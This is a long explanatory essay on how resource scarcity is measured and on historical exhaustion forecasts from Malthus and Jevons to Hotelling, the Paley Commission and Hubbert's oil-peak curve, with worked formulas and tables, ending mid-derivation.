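# Forecasts of resource exhaustion from Malthus to the present, and the real price of commodities since 1946

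## How scarcity is measured: reserves, years left and real prices

Forecasts of resource exhaustion are predictions that a growing population or economy will use up the food, fuel or metals it depends on. Modern forecasts start with Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. In 1865 the economist Stanley Jevons made a related argument about British coal. The best-known forecasts date from 1967 to 1980, when writers now called neo-Malthusians argued that growth in population and consumption would outrun finite resources. Some of them gave dates, which have passed without the predicted exhaustion. Meanwhile, prices of the same goods have soared and collapsed several times, often because of wars, embargoes or price controls unrelated to how much remained in the ground.

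In *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues looked for three signs of exhaustion in US government records on 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015: falling yearly output, a falling ratio of reserves to output, and rising prices after inflation. A mineral that shows none of these signs is unlikely to be near exhaustion. Any one sign alone is weak evidence, because output also falls when buyers switch to another material, prices rise for many reasons, and reserves include only known deposits that are profitable to mine.

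### Reserves and resources

The US Geological Survey, which compiles world figures every year, provides the usual definitions. USGS (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in the Earth's crust that people can extract profitably now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part that a producer could extract profitably on the date of the estimate. The classification depends on how sure geologists are that the material exists and whether it is profitable to extract. A deposit can therefore enter the reserves without a new discovery if the price rises or a new process makes poorer rock worth mining. It can drop out again if the price falls.

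USGS describes reserves as mining companies' "working inventory", limited by drilling costs, taxes, price and demand. Companies prove only enough reserves for a few decades because the drilling must be paid for now, while at 8% interest, $100 of metal sold thirty years from now is worth about $10 today. In the records that Pretis and colleagues assembled, the ratio of reserves to yearly output held steady at a median of around 50 years while output grew, and they suggest that this figure may reflect the industry's planning horizon. For oil and gas, *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources* (2012) likewise reports a nearly constant ratio of consumption to reserves worldwide.

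Copper shows how much reserves can change. In 1970 world reserves stood at about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes. Production since 1970 and current reserves add up to about 1.7 billion tonnes, slightly more than the 1.6 billion tonnes that geologists estimated in 1970 for all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits.

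The oil economist Morris Adelman wrote in *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* (1990), "There is no fixed stock, only a flow into current inventory." As evidence that oil had not become scarcer, he pointed to the worldwide cost of developing new reserves, which had been stable since 1955. His statement is better read as a claim about when people stop digging than as a denial that the planet is finite. They stop when the next tonne costs more than anyone will pay, with plenty still in the rock. Whether that point comes closer depends on what Adelman called a tug-of-war between diminishing returns and increasing knowledge.

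Growing reserves do not prove the optimists right, however. A discovery adds to reserves, but exploration also uses up unexplored ground. In the mathematical model of *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022), reserves can jump while the mineral becomes no less scarce, and the price can rise on the day of a find if it follows a long run of failed searches. Reserve figures are also less accurate than they look. USGS compiles them from national estimates, company reports and trade journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and some country totals stay unchanged for years because nobody has supplied a new one.

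### Years left

The static index is reserves divided by this year's use, or the number of years the reserves would last if use never changed. For example, a stock of 1,000 units with use of 25 a year would have a static index of 40.

Use of most minerals has grown, though, and the exponential index allows for that. Call the stock R, this year's use u and the yearly growth rate r. Use t years from now is then u·e^(rt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Adding up all use between now and year T means taking the area under that curve:

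total use = (u/r) · (e^(rT) − 1)

The stock is gone when total use equals R. Put R on the left, divide both sides by u, and write s for R/u, which is the static index:

s = (e^(rT) − 1)/r

Multiplying by r and adding 1 gives e^(rT) = 1 + r·s. Taking logarithms gives the exponential index:

T = ln(1 + r·s)/r

The physicist Albert Bartlett derived this formula step by step in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) and complained that politicians and business leaders showed little sign of understanding it. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* had already brought it to a large audience in 1972, using it for a table of depletion dates.

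For the invented stock, with use starting at 25 a year, the formula gives these lifetimes in years:

| Growth in use | Stock of 1,000 | Stock of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 40 | 200 |
| 2% a year | 29 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 22 | 48 |

At 5% growth, a stock five times larger lasts only 26 years longer. Use doubles about every fourteen years, so by year 22 it has tripled to 75 a year, and by year 48 it has reached 275. The size of the stock appears only inside the formula's logarithm, so even large changes to it have little effect, while the growth rate also divides the whole expression. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies the same formula to all the Earth's non-renewable energy, including the deuterium in seawater as fuel for nuclear fusion. They estimate that this stock would last about 25 billion years at present use, about 680 years if use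 grew by 3% a year, and under 150 years at the 15% growth they think demand from artificial intelligence could bring.

The arithmetic is right, and it is a useful warning to anyone reassured by the figure "forty years left". But it assumes that use grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone, then falls at once to zero. Bartlett stated this assumption openly, and chose it because endless growth was the declared aim of economic policy and he wanted to show where that aim led. The assumption describes markets poorly, because a material becomes expensive as it runs out, and buyers cut back or switch well before the end. The Club of Rome's book itself cautioned that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, such as ore grades, mining technology and substitution.

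The fixed stock is the larger problem. The exponential index allows for growth in use but still assumes constant reserves, so it corrects the error that makes the static index too long and keeps the one that makes it too short. Even multiplying the stock by five allows too little for copper, because production since 1970 and current reserves already add up to six times the 1970 reserves. Additions to reserves also arrive gradually. If companies top up the invented stock each year so that it always equals forty years of current use, a forecaster who recalculates the exponential index every January will get 22 years every time.

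Unlimited growth is still impossible. Krautkraemer (2005) points out in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* that any steady growth in oil use would eventually require yearly production heavier than the Earth. But the formula does not show whether growth will end through shortage or because people want something else.

### Nominal, real and time prices

Prices adjusted for inflation offer a way to measure scarcity without counting what is in the ground. Suppose a tonne of some metal costs $10 in one year and $15 in a later one, while an index of general prices doubles from 100 to 200. The nominal price, in the money of the day, has risen by 50%. In the first year's money, the later price is $15 ÷ 2, or $7.50, so the real price has fallen by 25%. Using the later year's money instead turns the earlier price into $20 and gives the same 25% fall.

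Economists convert nominal prices to real ones with a deflator, an index that compares the cost of a basket of goods with its cost in a base year. The Dallas Fed's *Deflating nominal values to real values* lists four common deflators for the United States, including the Consumer Price Index (CPI) and the GDP deflator, and over long periods the choice can alter the measured trend. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the CPI, the index rose from 278.802 in December 2021 to 296.797 in December 2022, so goods that cost $500 at the start cost $532.50 a year later. A commodity whose nominal price rose by less than 6.5% that year became cheaper in real terms.

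Time prices do not require a deflator. Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), divide a good's nominal price by nominal hourly income to get the hours of work needed to buy it. If the hourly wage in the metal example rises from $5 to $15, a tonne takes two hours of work to buy at first and one hour later. The metal's price has then risen by 50% in nominal terms but fallen by 25% in real terms and by half in time price.

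Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) tracks the time prices of 50 commodities. It presents not having to adjust for inflation as an advantage, which it is for comparisons across centuries or currencies. But wages rise mostly because workers produce more of everything. If a metal's real price stayed flat for fifty years while real wages grew, its time price would still fall. Time prices are therefore good evidence of what people can afford but weaker evidence that a material has become easier to obtain, and they depend on whose wage is used.

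### Why a price can stand for scarcity

Julian Simon, the American economist who became the best-known opponent of the neo-Malthusians, asked what evidence there would be if copper or oil were much scarcer than it is. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource 2*, he argued that the sign would be a persistent rise in price rather than an empty shelf. Long before the shelf emptied, people hoping to profit would hoard the material, and some would remain on sale at a high price, as some food does even in a famine. Traders who expect a shortage in ten years also buy now, which raises today's price.

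Economists split the price of a resource into two parts. Krautkraemer writes it as P = C + λ, where C is the cost of extracting one more unit and λ, the user cost, is what the owner gives up by selling that unit today instead of keeping it for later. Extraction cost alone is a poor guide to scarcity because it leaves out the future and demand, which may be growing faster than costs are falling. User cost would be the best measure of scarcity in the ground, but it is hard to observe because deposits are seldom sold simply as deposits. The market price includes both parts, and anyone can look it up.

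Scarcity should raise a commodity's real price, but other things can raise it too. Simon noted that when OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised the price of oil in 1973, the cost of producing it had not changed. Pretis and colleagues record that thallium, a minor metal, became more expensive in the early 1990s because production in the United States shut down. A boom in demand can also keep prices high for years while companies build new mines, which reflects a shortage of mines and not necessarily of ore. In IIED's *Findings and Implications*, a draft chapter of 2001, the mineral economist John Tilton lists wars, strikes, booms, cartels, under-investment and bad policy as the causes of past mineral shortages, but not depletion. In his account, depletion would instead push up real costs slowly and persistently over decades.

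Exchange rates also affect measured prices, because traders quote most commodities in dollars. If the euro rises from $1.00 to $1.25, a tonne that still sells for €100 goes from $100 to $125, and a chart in dollars shows a 25% increase that a chart in euros does not.

Prices can also understate scarcity. When a government caps a price, scarcity shows up as queues and rationing instead, and when the cap is lifted, several years of pressure appear as a single jump in price. Traders can fail to look far enough ahead. Pretis and colleagues warn that long-run scarcity may not raise prices in the short or medium term, until it becomes clear that exhaustion is near and substitutes are few. Market prices also leave out damage that nobody pays for. Tilton concluded that prices therefore understate the true cost of minerals at any given moment, but he was unsure how this affects the trend, because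 governments have been making companies pay for more of the damage.

Because so many things move a price, the length of the record matters a great deal. In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook used a computer to fit a curve to a recent rise in the price of mercury, and projected a steep climb. The price returned to its long decline almost immediately.

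## The first forecasts and the theory of exhaustible resources, 1798–1931

### Malthus's two series

Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798 to answer William Godwin, an English radical, and the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who both expected human society to improve without limit. He assumed that people need food and that the attraction between men and women will stay about as strong as it is. He concluded that population always tends to grow but can never stay above the number that the food supply will support.

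He then compared how fast each could grow. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, population had doubled in about 25 years, and he took that as the rate of growth without any check. With food he tried to be generous. British farmers might double their output in the first 25 years, he allowed, but he could not believe that they would double it again in the next 25, when they had already taken up the good land. The most he would suppose was that every 25 years added as much food as the island produced in 1798. Population then grows by multiplication (1, 2, 4, 8), which Malthus called a geometrical ratio, and food by addition (1, 2, 3, 4), an arithmetical ratio. For Britain, which he thought had about seven million people, he reached these figures:

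| Years from 1798 | Population without checks (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus carried the series further for the whole world. After 225 years, or nine periods of 25 years, population would have doubled nine times, from 1 to 512, while food would have grown by nine equal additions, from 1 to 10. After 300 years the ratio of population to food would be 4,096 to 13.

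Population cannot outgrow the food supply as these figures imply, because people cannot live without food, so something must be holding it back strongly. Malthus sorted the causes into two checks. The preventive check lowers births, because people who foresee that they could not support a family marry late or never. The positive check raises deaths, including those of infants, through poor diet, disease and, when these are not enough, famine. In 1798 he held that both checks came down to misery or vice, since he assumed that most people who put off marriage would not stay chaste.

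He also argued that the checks would produce a cycle. When population grows faster than food, more workers compete for jobs, and wages fall relative to the price of food. Fewer people marry, and population stops growing. Cheap labour encourages farmers to clear new land and improve existing farmland, until the food supply catches up and the cycle starts again. Malthus thought historians had missed this cycle partly because nominal wages seldom fall. They stay the same while food prices rise, so real wages drop.

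Condorcet had also seen that population might one day outgrow food, but he thought that day was far in the future. Malthus replied that the pressure had always existed and was at work as he wrote. The *Essay* therefore gives no date when food would run out. The neo-Malthusians of the 1960s did give dates, which made their claim different and more testable.

Malthus treated the 1803 edition as a new work. In its preface he wrote that he had tried to soften the harshest conclusions of the first version and now accepted a check on population that was neither vice nor misery. He called this check moral restraint, meaning that people delay marriage for prudent reasons and remain chaste while they wait. This changed the argument considerably, because if people can limit their numbers by choice, poverty has a remedy. Malthus wrote that the conclusions of 1798 kept their full force only for readers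 who thought any check worse than the evils it relieved. He doubted that moral restraint had done much so far, though he said he would be "very glad" to believe himself mistaken. He kept the two ratios in every edition, and for the sixth, in 1826, he added new census figures and a table for converting a country's percentage growth into a doubling time.

In his 1817 preface, Malthus drew a conclusion from too few years. The *Essay* had first appeared during a great war and a trade boom, when the demand for men was so high that few readers could imagine a surplus. He thought the period since then had confirmed his principles "in the most marked manner". But he was writing two years after Waterloo, when discharged soldiers were looking for work in a slump, and the cold summer of 1816, which followed the eruption of Tambora in present-day Indonesia, had ruined harvests across western Europe.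 The end of the war and the eruption would have caused much of that distress at any level of population.

### Testing Malthus on English wages

England is a good place to test the argument because its records of wages and population go back to the Middle Ages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, assembled the real wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of population, decade by decade, from 1250 to 1860. Their simplest model puts Malthus's reasoning about land into one equation:

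W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, L the number of workers, Z the fixed amount of land, and α the importance of land in production. A is productivity, or how much people produce from given land and labour. When more workers share the same land, each extra worker adds less output and wages fall. If α were one half, halving the population would raise wages by about 41%.

Malthus's account of wages fits England from 1300 to 1630 very well. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, cut the population by half, and real wages rose substantially. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had risen in between, the same number of people would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that it did not grow before 1600.

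The other half of his mechanism, in which higher wages speed up population growth and the growth then pushes wages back down, was weak. By their estimate, a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, while a population that doubles every 25 years grows by 32% per decade. More than a century after a plague, half of the population loss still remained. Wages could therefore stay far above subsistence for generations, contrary to what later writers called the iron law of wages.

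After 1600 wages began to exceed what the old relationship between population and wages would predict. Bouscasse and colleagues put productivity growth at about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Malthus could easily have missed the earlier growth, because 2% per decade is hardly noticeable in one lifetime. In the eighteenth century rapid population growth also offset its effect on wages, so real wages stagnated much as his theory predicts.

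The dating depends on an assumption the economists themselves call strong, that employers paid workers what the last worker hired added to output. Other estimates differ. Gregory Clark's series puts productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, a result he has found hard to explain, while Robert Allen estimates that farm productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. The return to the starting point by 1630 is a firmer finding because it is visible in the wage and population figures without a model.

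### After 1800

In the nineteenth century British wages and population rose together for decades, which Malthus had not expected. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, because steam engines ran on coal rather than on the produce of fields and woods.

Britain also did not have to grow all its own food. In the 1860s Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, listed wheat, dairy produce, meat and eggs among the goods the country had begun to buy abroad, and by 1914 imports met about four-fifths of its demand for wheat. Malthus had warned in a note to his 1826 edition against the belief that plenty in one country generally makes up for scarcity in another, but railways and steamships later made that belief much safer. British wheat yields also rose, from about two tonnes per hectare in the late nineteenth century to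 usually seven or eight now, and the Green Revolution of the 1960s brought high-yielding grain to Asia.

The falling birth rate was the strongest evidence against Malthus's theory. In England and Wales it fell from about 35 births per thousand people a year in the 1870s to about 15 in the early 1930s, while incomes were rising. Married couples were having fewer children, often by using contraception, which Malthus had condemned. *Capitalism at Work* quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter on the false alarm over population. He wrote of a spectacular fall in births alongside a "torrent of unsaleable foodstuffs and raw materials".

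The 225 years in Malthus's calculation ended in 2023. His starting figure of a thousand million people was about right, and by 2023 there were about eight thousand million. Feeding them takes at least eight times as much food as in 1798, so his tenfold increase in food was a fair guess. His 512-fold increase in population was more than sixty times too large, but he had described it as growth without checks. Growth was checked by richer parents choosing smaller families, whereas his theory implied that higher incomes would lead to larger ones.

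### Jevons and British coal

Coal had eased the limit that land set on Britain, and Jevons asked what would happen when coal became the limit. He had better data than Malthus. Britain began to collect official returns of coal output in 1854, when its mines raised 64.7 million tons. Estimates from the previous few years had been poor, ranging from 31.5 to 56.6 million tons.

He worked out a growth rate from the returns. Coal raised from British mines, which he called consumption although it included exports, grew by an average of 3.26% a year between 1854 and 1863. Because trade rises and falls, he preferred to compare two busy years, 1854 and 1861, which gave 3.7%. He settled on 3½% and applied it to the 83.6 million tons raised in 1861. At that rate, output grows 31.19-fold in a century (1.035 to the power of 100), which gives 2,607.5 million tons for 1961.

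The table compares these projections with actual output, in millions of long tons (1.016 tonnes each). Output figures up to 1921 come from *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 1961 figure, which a minister gave Parliament, comes from Hansard's *Coal production* and covers deep mines only.

| Year | Jevons's 3½% growth | Actual output |
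|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |
| 1921 | 658.6 | 163.3 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | 181.9 |

In 1871 the projection was off by only half a million tons. Growth then slowed to a little over 2% a year, and output peaked in 1913 at 287.4 million long tons, compared with the 500 million that growth at 3½% would have produced. Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019) gives the same peak in metric units, as 292 million tonnes. Output was low in 1921 because a lockout closed the mines for about three months, but it had already fallen to 229.5 million tons in 1920. By 1961 the projection was fourteen times actual output.

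Jevons used the figure of 2,607.5 million tons of coal a year, like Malthus's ratio of 512 to 10, to show that growth could not continue. He did not expect Britain ever to burn that much. He added up the whole series from 1861 to 1970, got about 100,000 million tons, and compared it with the geologist Edward Hull's estimate of 83,000 million tons of available coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. That stock would have lasted about 990 years at the 1861 rate of use, but only about 104 at 3½% growth, or in Jevons's words "rather more than a century". The Club of Rome later used the same two measures, the static and exponential indices. Jevons also saw that a larger stock would make little difference. Half as much coal again, he wrote, would put off the climax of growth by perhaps a generation, though at his own growth rate the delay would be about twelve years.

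Jevons expected coal to become more expensive. In the preface to his second edition, in 1866, he complained that people imagined the seams swept clean like a cellar, and he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" because nobody could ever reach the bottom. Miners would have to go deeper, and the cost of a shaft rises much faster than its depth. Companies also had to risk the money years before any coal came up; the pit at Monkwearmouth had taken twenty years to sink. He estimated that an average depth of 2,000 feet would double the price of fuel. Perhaps within a lifetime, coal would cost enough to injure Britain's manufacturing supremacy and end the country's "progressive condition". One newspaper correspondent claimed that his assumptions implied 576 million people in Britain by 1961, a figure Jevons had never given.

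Jevons's forecast about coal was good. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) credits him with foreseeing the industry's fate, and attributes the peak in British output to rising mining costs, foreign competition and politics. Jevons had expected other countries to overtake British output, and the United States did so in 1899.

Jevons wrongly thought the end of cheap coal would end the growth of national wealth, because he could see nothing to replace it. The physicist John Tyndall had told him that he saw no prospect of a substitute for coal as a source of power. Jevons also argued against relying on petroleum, saying that the special coals from which manufacturers made oil would soon be gone and that one of the best beds would last twenty years at most. Coal met more than 95% of British energy demand in 1900 and almost half in 1970, but less than 3% by 2023, as gas, nuclear power and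 renewables replaced it. British incomes are now several times what they were in 1865.

Jevons also called the idea of importing coal "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". Since 2001, Britain has imported more coal than it has mined. In 2025 its mines produced 120,000 tonnes and it imported 1.65 million, according to DUKES's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), part of the government's yearly energy statistics. Great Britain still has about 3,800 million tonnes of coal worth mining, according to the same statistics. Dividing that by 2025 output gives a static index of nearly 32,000 years, which is so long only because there is very little demand for the coal.

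### Efficiency and the use of coal

Many of Jevons's critics expected better engines to make the coal supply last longer. He answered that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. An industry's total coal use is the number of works multiplied by the coal each burns. If ironmakers use less coal per ton of iron, their profits rise and attract new capital. Iron becomes cheaper, buyers want more of it, and eventually the added furnaces burn more coal than the greater efficiency saves. Even if coal use in ironmaking does not rise, cheaper iron stimulates other industries that use coal.

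Jevons took his evidence from the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that, as Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". John Smeaton, James Watt and the Cornish engineers each cut the coal needed for a given amount of work, and each saving opened new uses. An average engine in 1769 could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal; by 1859 the figure for Cornish engines was 54 million. Jevons called the gain at least tenfold, though he suspected that the later figure was for a larger measure of coal, which would make the average gain nearer sevenfold. He expected the next great improvement, an efficient hot-air engine, to raise coal use again by making steam ploughs and sewage pumping profitable.

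Whether greater efficiency raises total coal use depends on how strongly demand for useful work responds to its cost. Suppose that demand for useful work rises by η% when its cost falls by 1%, and that fuel is the only cost. Doubling efficiency then halves the cost of work and multiplies demand for it by 2^η. Each unit of work needs half as much coal, so coal use is multiplied by 2^(η − 1). Coal use rises by 41% if η is 1.5 and falls by 29% if η is 0.5. Economists now call the increase in demand caused by greater efficiency the rebound effect. They call the case where it outweighs the saving the Jevons paradox.

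In the 1860s steam power was still replacing horses, water and hand labour, so a high η was plausible. But Jevons's historical evidence cannot prove that greater efficiency raised coal use, because population, capital and trade were growing at the same time and would have raised it anyway. He made an exception for households, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought that savings there would mostly last, presumably because people want only so much warmth. The argument applies much better to a new source of power with many uses still to come than to one for which demand is already met.

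### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist and statistician Harold Hotelling worked out how fast mine owners would sell a mineral if everyone knew it was running out and the owners cared only about their own profit. Neither Malthus nor Jevons had explained this. Conservationists at the time were complaining that minerals were too cheap and that companies were using them up too fast.

Take an owner with one tonne in the ground, which would bring $100 today after the cost of extraction. If the interest rate is 10%, selling now and lending the money gives $110 next year. Waiting makes sense only if the tonne will bring more than $110, after costs, next year. When owners expect that, they hold back, supply shrinks and today's price rises until waiting no longer pays. When they expect less than $110, they hurry to sell and today's price falls. The market settles only when they are indifferent:

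P₁ − C₁ = (1 + r) · (P₀ − C₀)

P is the price, C the cost of extracting a tonne, r the interest rate, and the small numbers mark the year. P − C is the user cost from Krautkraemer's equation, so the rule is that user cost grows at the rate of interest. *Hotelling's Theorem* gives a simpler version, in which the price of oil itself rises at the interest rate, but that holds only when extraction costs nothing or its cost rises at the same rate. The same page explains that owners have a strong selfish reason not to use up their oil too quickly, which would have surprised the conservationists.

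The rule fixes how fast user cost rises, and the size of the stock fixes where it starts. Suppose competing owners hold 150 tonnes to sell over two years. Extraction costs $20 a tonne, interest is 10%, and buyers take 200 − P tonnes a year at a price of P dollars. If owners sell q tonnes in the first year, the price is 200 − q and user cost is 180 − q. They sell the other 150 − q tonnes in the second year, at a price of 50 + q and a user cost of 30 + q. The rule requires:

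30 + q = 1.1 · (180 − q)

This gives q = 80. Owners sell 80 tonnes at $120 in the first year and 70 tonnes at $130 in the second. User cost rises by 10%, from $100 to $110, but the market price rises by only 8.3% because extraction cost has not changed. Hotelling also studied monopoly. In this example, a monopolist would spread sales more evenly, selling about 76 tonnes at $124 and then 74 at $126, which conserves more of the resource in the first year but leaves buyers worse off overall.

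If prospectors unexpectedly find 21 more tonnes at the start of the second year, owners have 91 tonnes to sell instead of 70. The price falls from $120 to $109, although everyone had expected it to rise to $130, which was correct for the stock then known. Had the owners known about the extra tonnes from the start, they would have charged $110 in the first year and $119 in the second. Every unexpected find lowers the whole price path, and a run of them can keep the price falling for decades.

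Falling extraction costs can do the same without any surprise. In the next example, the extraction cost starts at $90 a tonne and falls by 3% a year as methods improve. User cost starts at $10 a tonne and rises by 3% a year, the rate of interest.

| Year | Extraction cost | User cost | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.0 | $10.0 | $100.0 |
| 20 | $48.9 | $18.1 | $67.0 |
| 40 | $26.6 | $32.6 | $59.2 |
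| 60 | $14.5 | $58.9 | $73.4 |
| 80 | $7.9 | $106.4 | $114.3 |

The price falls for 37 years, although owners follow the rule exactly and the stock shrinks every year. The price returns to $100 only in about year 75. An observer would conclude from the first four decades that the mineral was becoming more abundant, but might predict a crisis from the last two alone.

Hotelling's rule is hard to check against market prices because user cost, the part of the price that must rise, is seldom visible. This is a difficulty for every statistical test of long price records. User cost may also stay small for a long time. If a company can find and prove a new tonne for $5, no buyer will pay much more than $5 for a tonne in somebody else's deposit, and user cost will follow the cost of exploration rather than the rate of interest. Adelman found that the cost of developing new oil reserves was stable,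 which suggests that oil was in this position for decades. The rule also assumes that owners can wait. An owner who fears expropriation, or who shares an oilfield with neighbours pumping from the same pool, has a strong reason to sell now.

Hotelling may not have had oil in mind when he devised his rule. climatechange.ie's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics* summarises a study of his archives that found he had not designed the rule to investigate energy markets. The summary appeared just after oil prices had fallen to record lows, which the rule had not predicted.

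## Postwar shortage fears and the first long-run studies, 1946–1966

### The end of price controls and the Korean War boom

During the Second World War the US government capped the prices of most goods. The law behind the caps lapsed on 30 June 1946, Congress revived a weaker version in late July, and President Harry Truman lifted most of the remaining caps in November. Consumer prices rose by about 15% in the second half of the year, and some raw materials rose much faster. Barnett (1961), in *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity*, divided US raw-material prices by an index of all wholesale prices. On that measure timber rose by 29% between 1946 and 1947, and minerals rose by 18% between 1946 and 1948. Most of the increase came from pressure on prices that had built up under the caps, since forests and ore bodies had not shrunk nearly that much in so short a time.

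The trend in the real price of oil to 1966 depends on the starting year. The average price of American crude at the well was $1.41 a barrel in 1946 and $2.60 in 1948. After adjustment for consumer prices, oil became 23% more expensive between 1946 and 1966, but 18% cheaper between 1948 and 1966.

Commodity prices jumped again when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Governments built up stockpiles, manufacturers bought ahead of expected shortages, and the prices of tin, rubber and wool more than doubled within months. The increase came from demand, as mines and plantations kept producing. Cooper (1975), in *Resource Needs Revisited*, recalls a series of "hasty and somewhat panicky reports" on American supplies. In January 1951 Truman appointed a commission to study the country's long-range needs, and four days later his government froze most prices again. The boom was over by the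 time the commission finished in June 1952.

### The Paley Commission

The President's Materials Policy Commission is better known as the Paley Commission, after its chairman, William Paley, the head of CBS. In their five-volume report, *Resources for Freedom*, the commissioners warned that growing consumption was "pressing harder and harder against resources" (reprinted in *Evolving Concerns*, another of IIED's 2001 draft chapters). They wrote that the United States was running out of "the evident, the cheap, the accessible", but rejected the idea that the world would one day use up the last ounce of a mineral. Like Jevons on coal, they expected depletion to appear as rising cost. They advised the country to buy its materials wherever they were cheapest, with due regard for security, and called self-sufficiency a "self-imposed blockade".

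The commissioners then projected how much of each material Americans would use in 1975, assuming that its price would keep the same relation to other prices as in 1950. Cooper compared the projections with actual use in 1972, the last year before the price shocks of the 1970s. He thought this fair because the commissioners had used 1975 as shorthand for some time in the 1970s. These are four of the 24 minerals and fuels he checked:

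| Material | Projected rise in US use, 1950–75 | Actual rise, 1950–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 142% | 282% |
| Aluminium | 291% | 382% |
| Copper | 43% | 31% |
| Magnesium | 1,845% | 473% |

The commissioners had underestimated economic growth. They could not see how Americans would pay for more than 60 to 75 million telephones in 1975, but there were 116 million by 1972. In *Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*, Landsberg compared the projections with the actual 1975 figures and found that the commissioners had missed the length of the baby boom and expected 193 million people instead of 216 million. Even though the economy grew faster than expected, the projections of materials use were too high for 17 of Cooper's 24 materials, and the average error was 46%.

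Higher prices explain some of this. Copper's price rose by 139% while wholesale prices in general rose by 46%, so its real price went up by about 64%, which gave buyers good reason to use less. But Cooper found that for 11 of the 24 materials the error was in the opposite direction from the one the price change would predict. More recycling does not explain it either, because scrap recovery fell short of the projection for all six metals that had one. Factories learned to make more from each ton of material faster than the commissioners had allowed for, and Cooper concluded that the commission had mainly ignored technical change beyond what was known in 1950.

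By contrast, the commissioners underestimated the non-communist world's 1972 use of 11 of the 15 products they projected for it. Cooper suggests that growing demand abroad may have raised mineral prices and so caused some of the saving in the United States. The overestimates of American use are therefore weaker evidence against scarcity than they appear.

The commissioners forecast total energy use more accurately. They assumed that it would grow as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and Landsberg found that it grew by 3.1%. He thought the forecast was better than the reasoning behind it, because the commissioners had stressed how much energy could be saved and then assumed no savings. The two reviewers used different projections for natural gas from the same five volumes. Landsberg credits the commissioners with foreseeing that gas use would at least triple, as it did.

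Landsberg also noticed that the report's index has no entry for the Middle East. Venezuela was then the main foreign supplier of oil to the United States, and American companies ran its oil industry. The commissioners' advice to buy from the cheapest source was sounder in 1952, when doing so carried little political risk, than it would have been in 1973.

### Hubbert's curve

Marion King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell's research laboratory in Houston, made a more specific forecast for oil. In March 1956 he told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert 1956), he started from past growth in US crude output, which had grown by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. The country had taken 80 years to produce the first half of its total output up to the end of 1955,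 and 16 years to produce the second half.

Jevons had used a growth rate of this kind to show that growth must stop. Hubbert wanted to know when, and he used two principles. First, output from a fixed stock begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. Second, the area under a graph of output against time equals the total amount produced, because output per year, P, is the rate of change of the total produced so far, Q (P = dQ/dt). The area under the curve therefore cannot be larger than the amount of recoverable oil, whatever the curve's shape.

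Hubbert estimated that the United States would ultimately produce 150 billion barrels of oil. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated 110 billion for the country's land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery was improving, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. Each grid rectangle on his graph represented 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve could cover only six rectangles. Past output had already filled slightly more than two, and output was still rising. Old fields also produce their last oil slowly, so the curve needed room for a long decline. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that did not peak at about 1965. He then raised the total to 200 billion barrels, adding as much oil as eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, but the peak moved only to about 1970.

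He drew these curves by eye. In later work he used a formula, the logistic curve, which puts the peak exactly at the halfway point. Call the total recoverable oil U, and suppose that output follows

P = k · Q · (1 − Q/U)

where k is a constant growth rate. Early on, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows almost exponentially. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero and pulls output down with it. P is largest when its derivative with respect to Q, k · (1 − 2Q/U), is zero, and that happens when Q = U/2. On this curve the ratio of oil produced to oil remaining, Q/(U − Q), grows at the rate k and reaches 1 at the peak. The number of years until the peak is therefore

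T = ln((U − Q)/Q)/k

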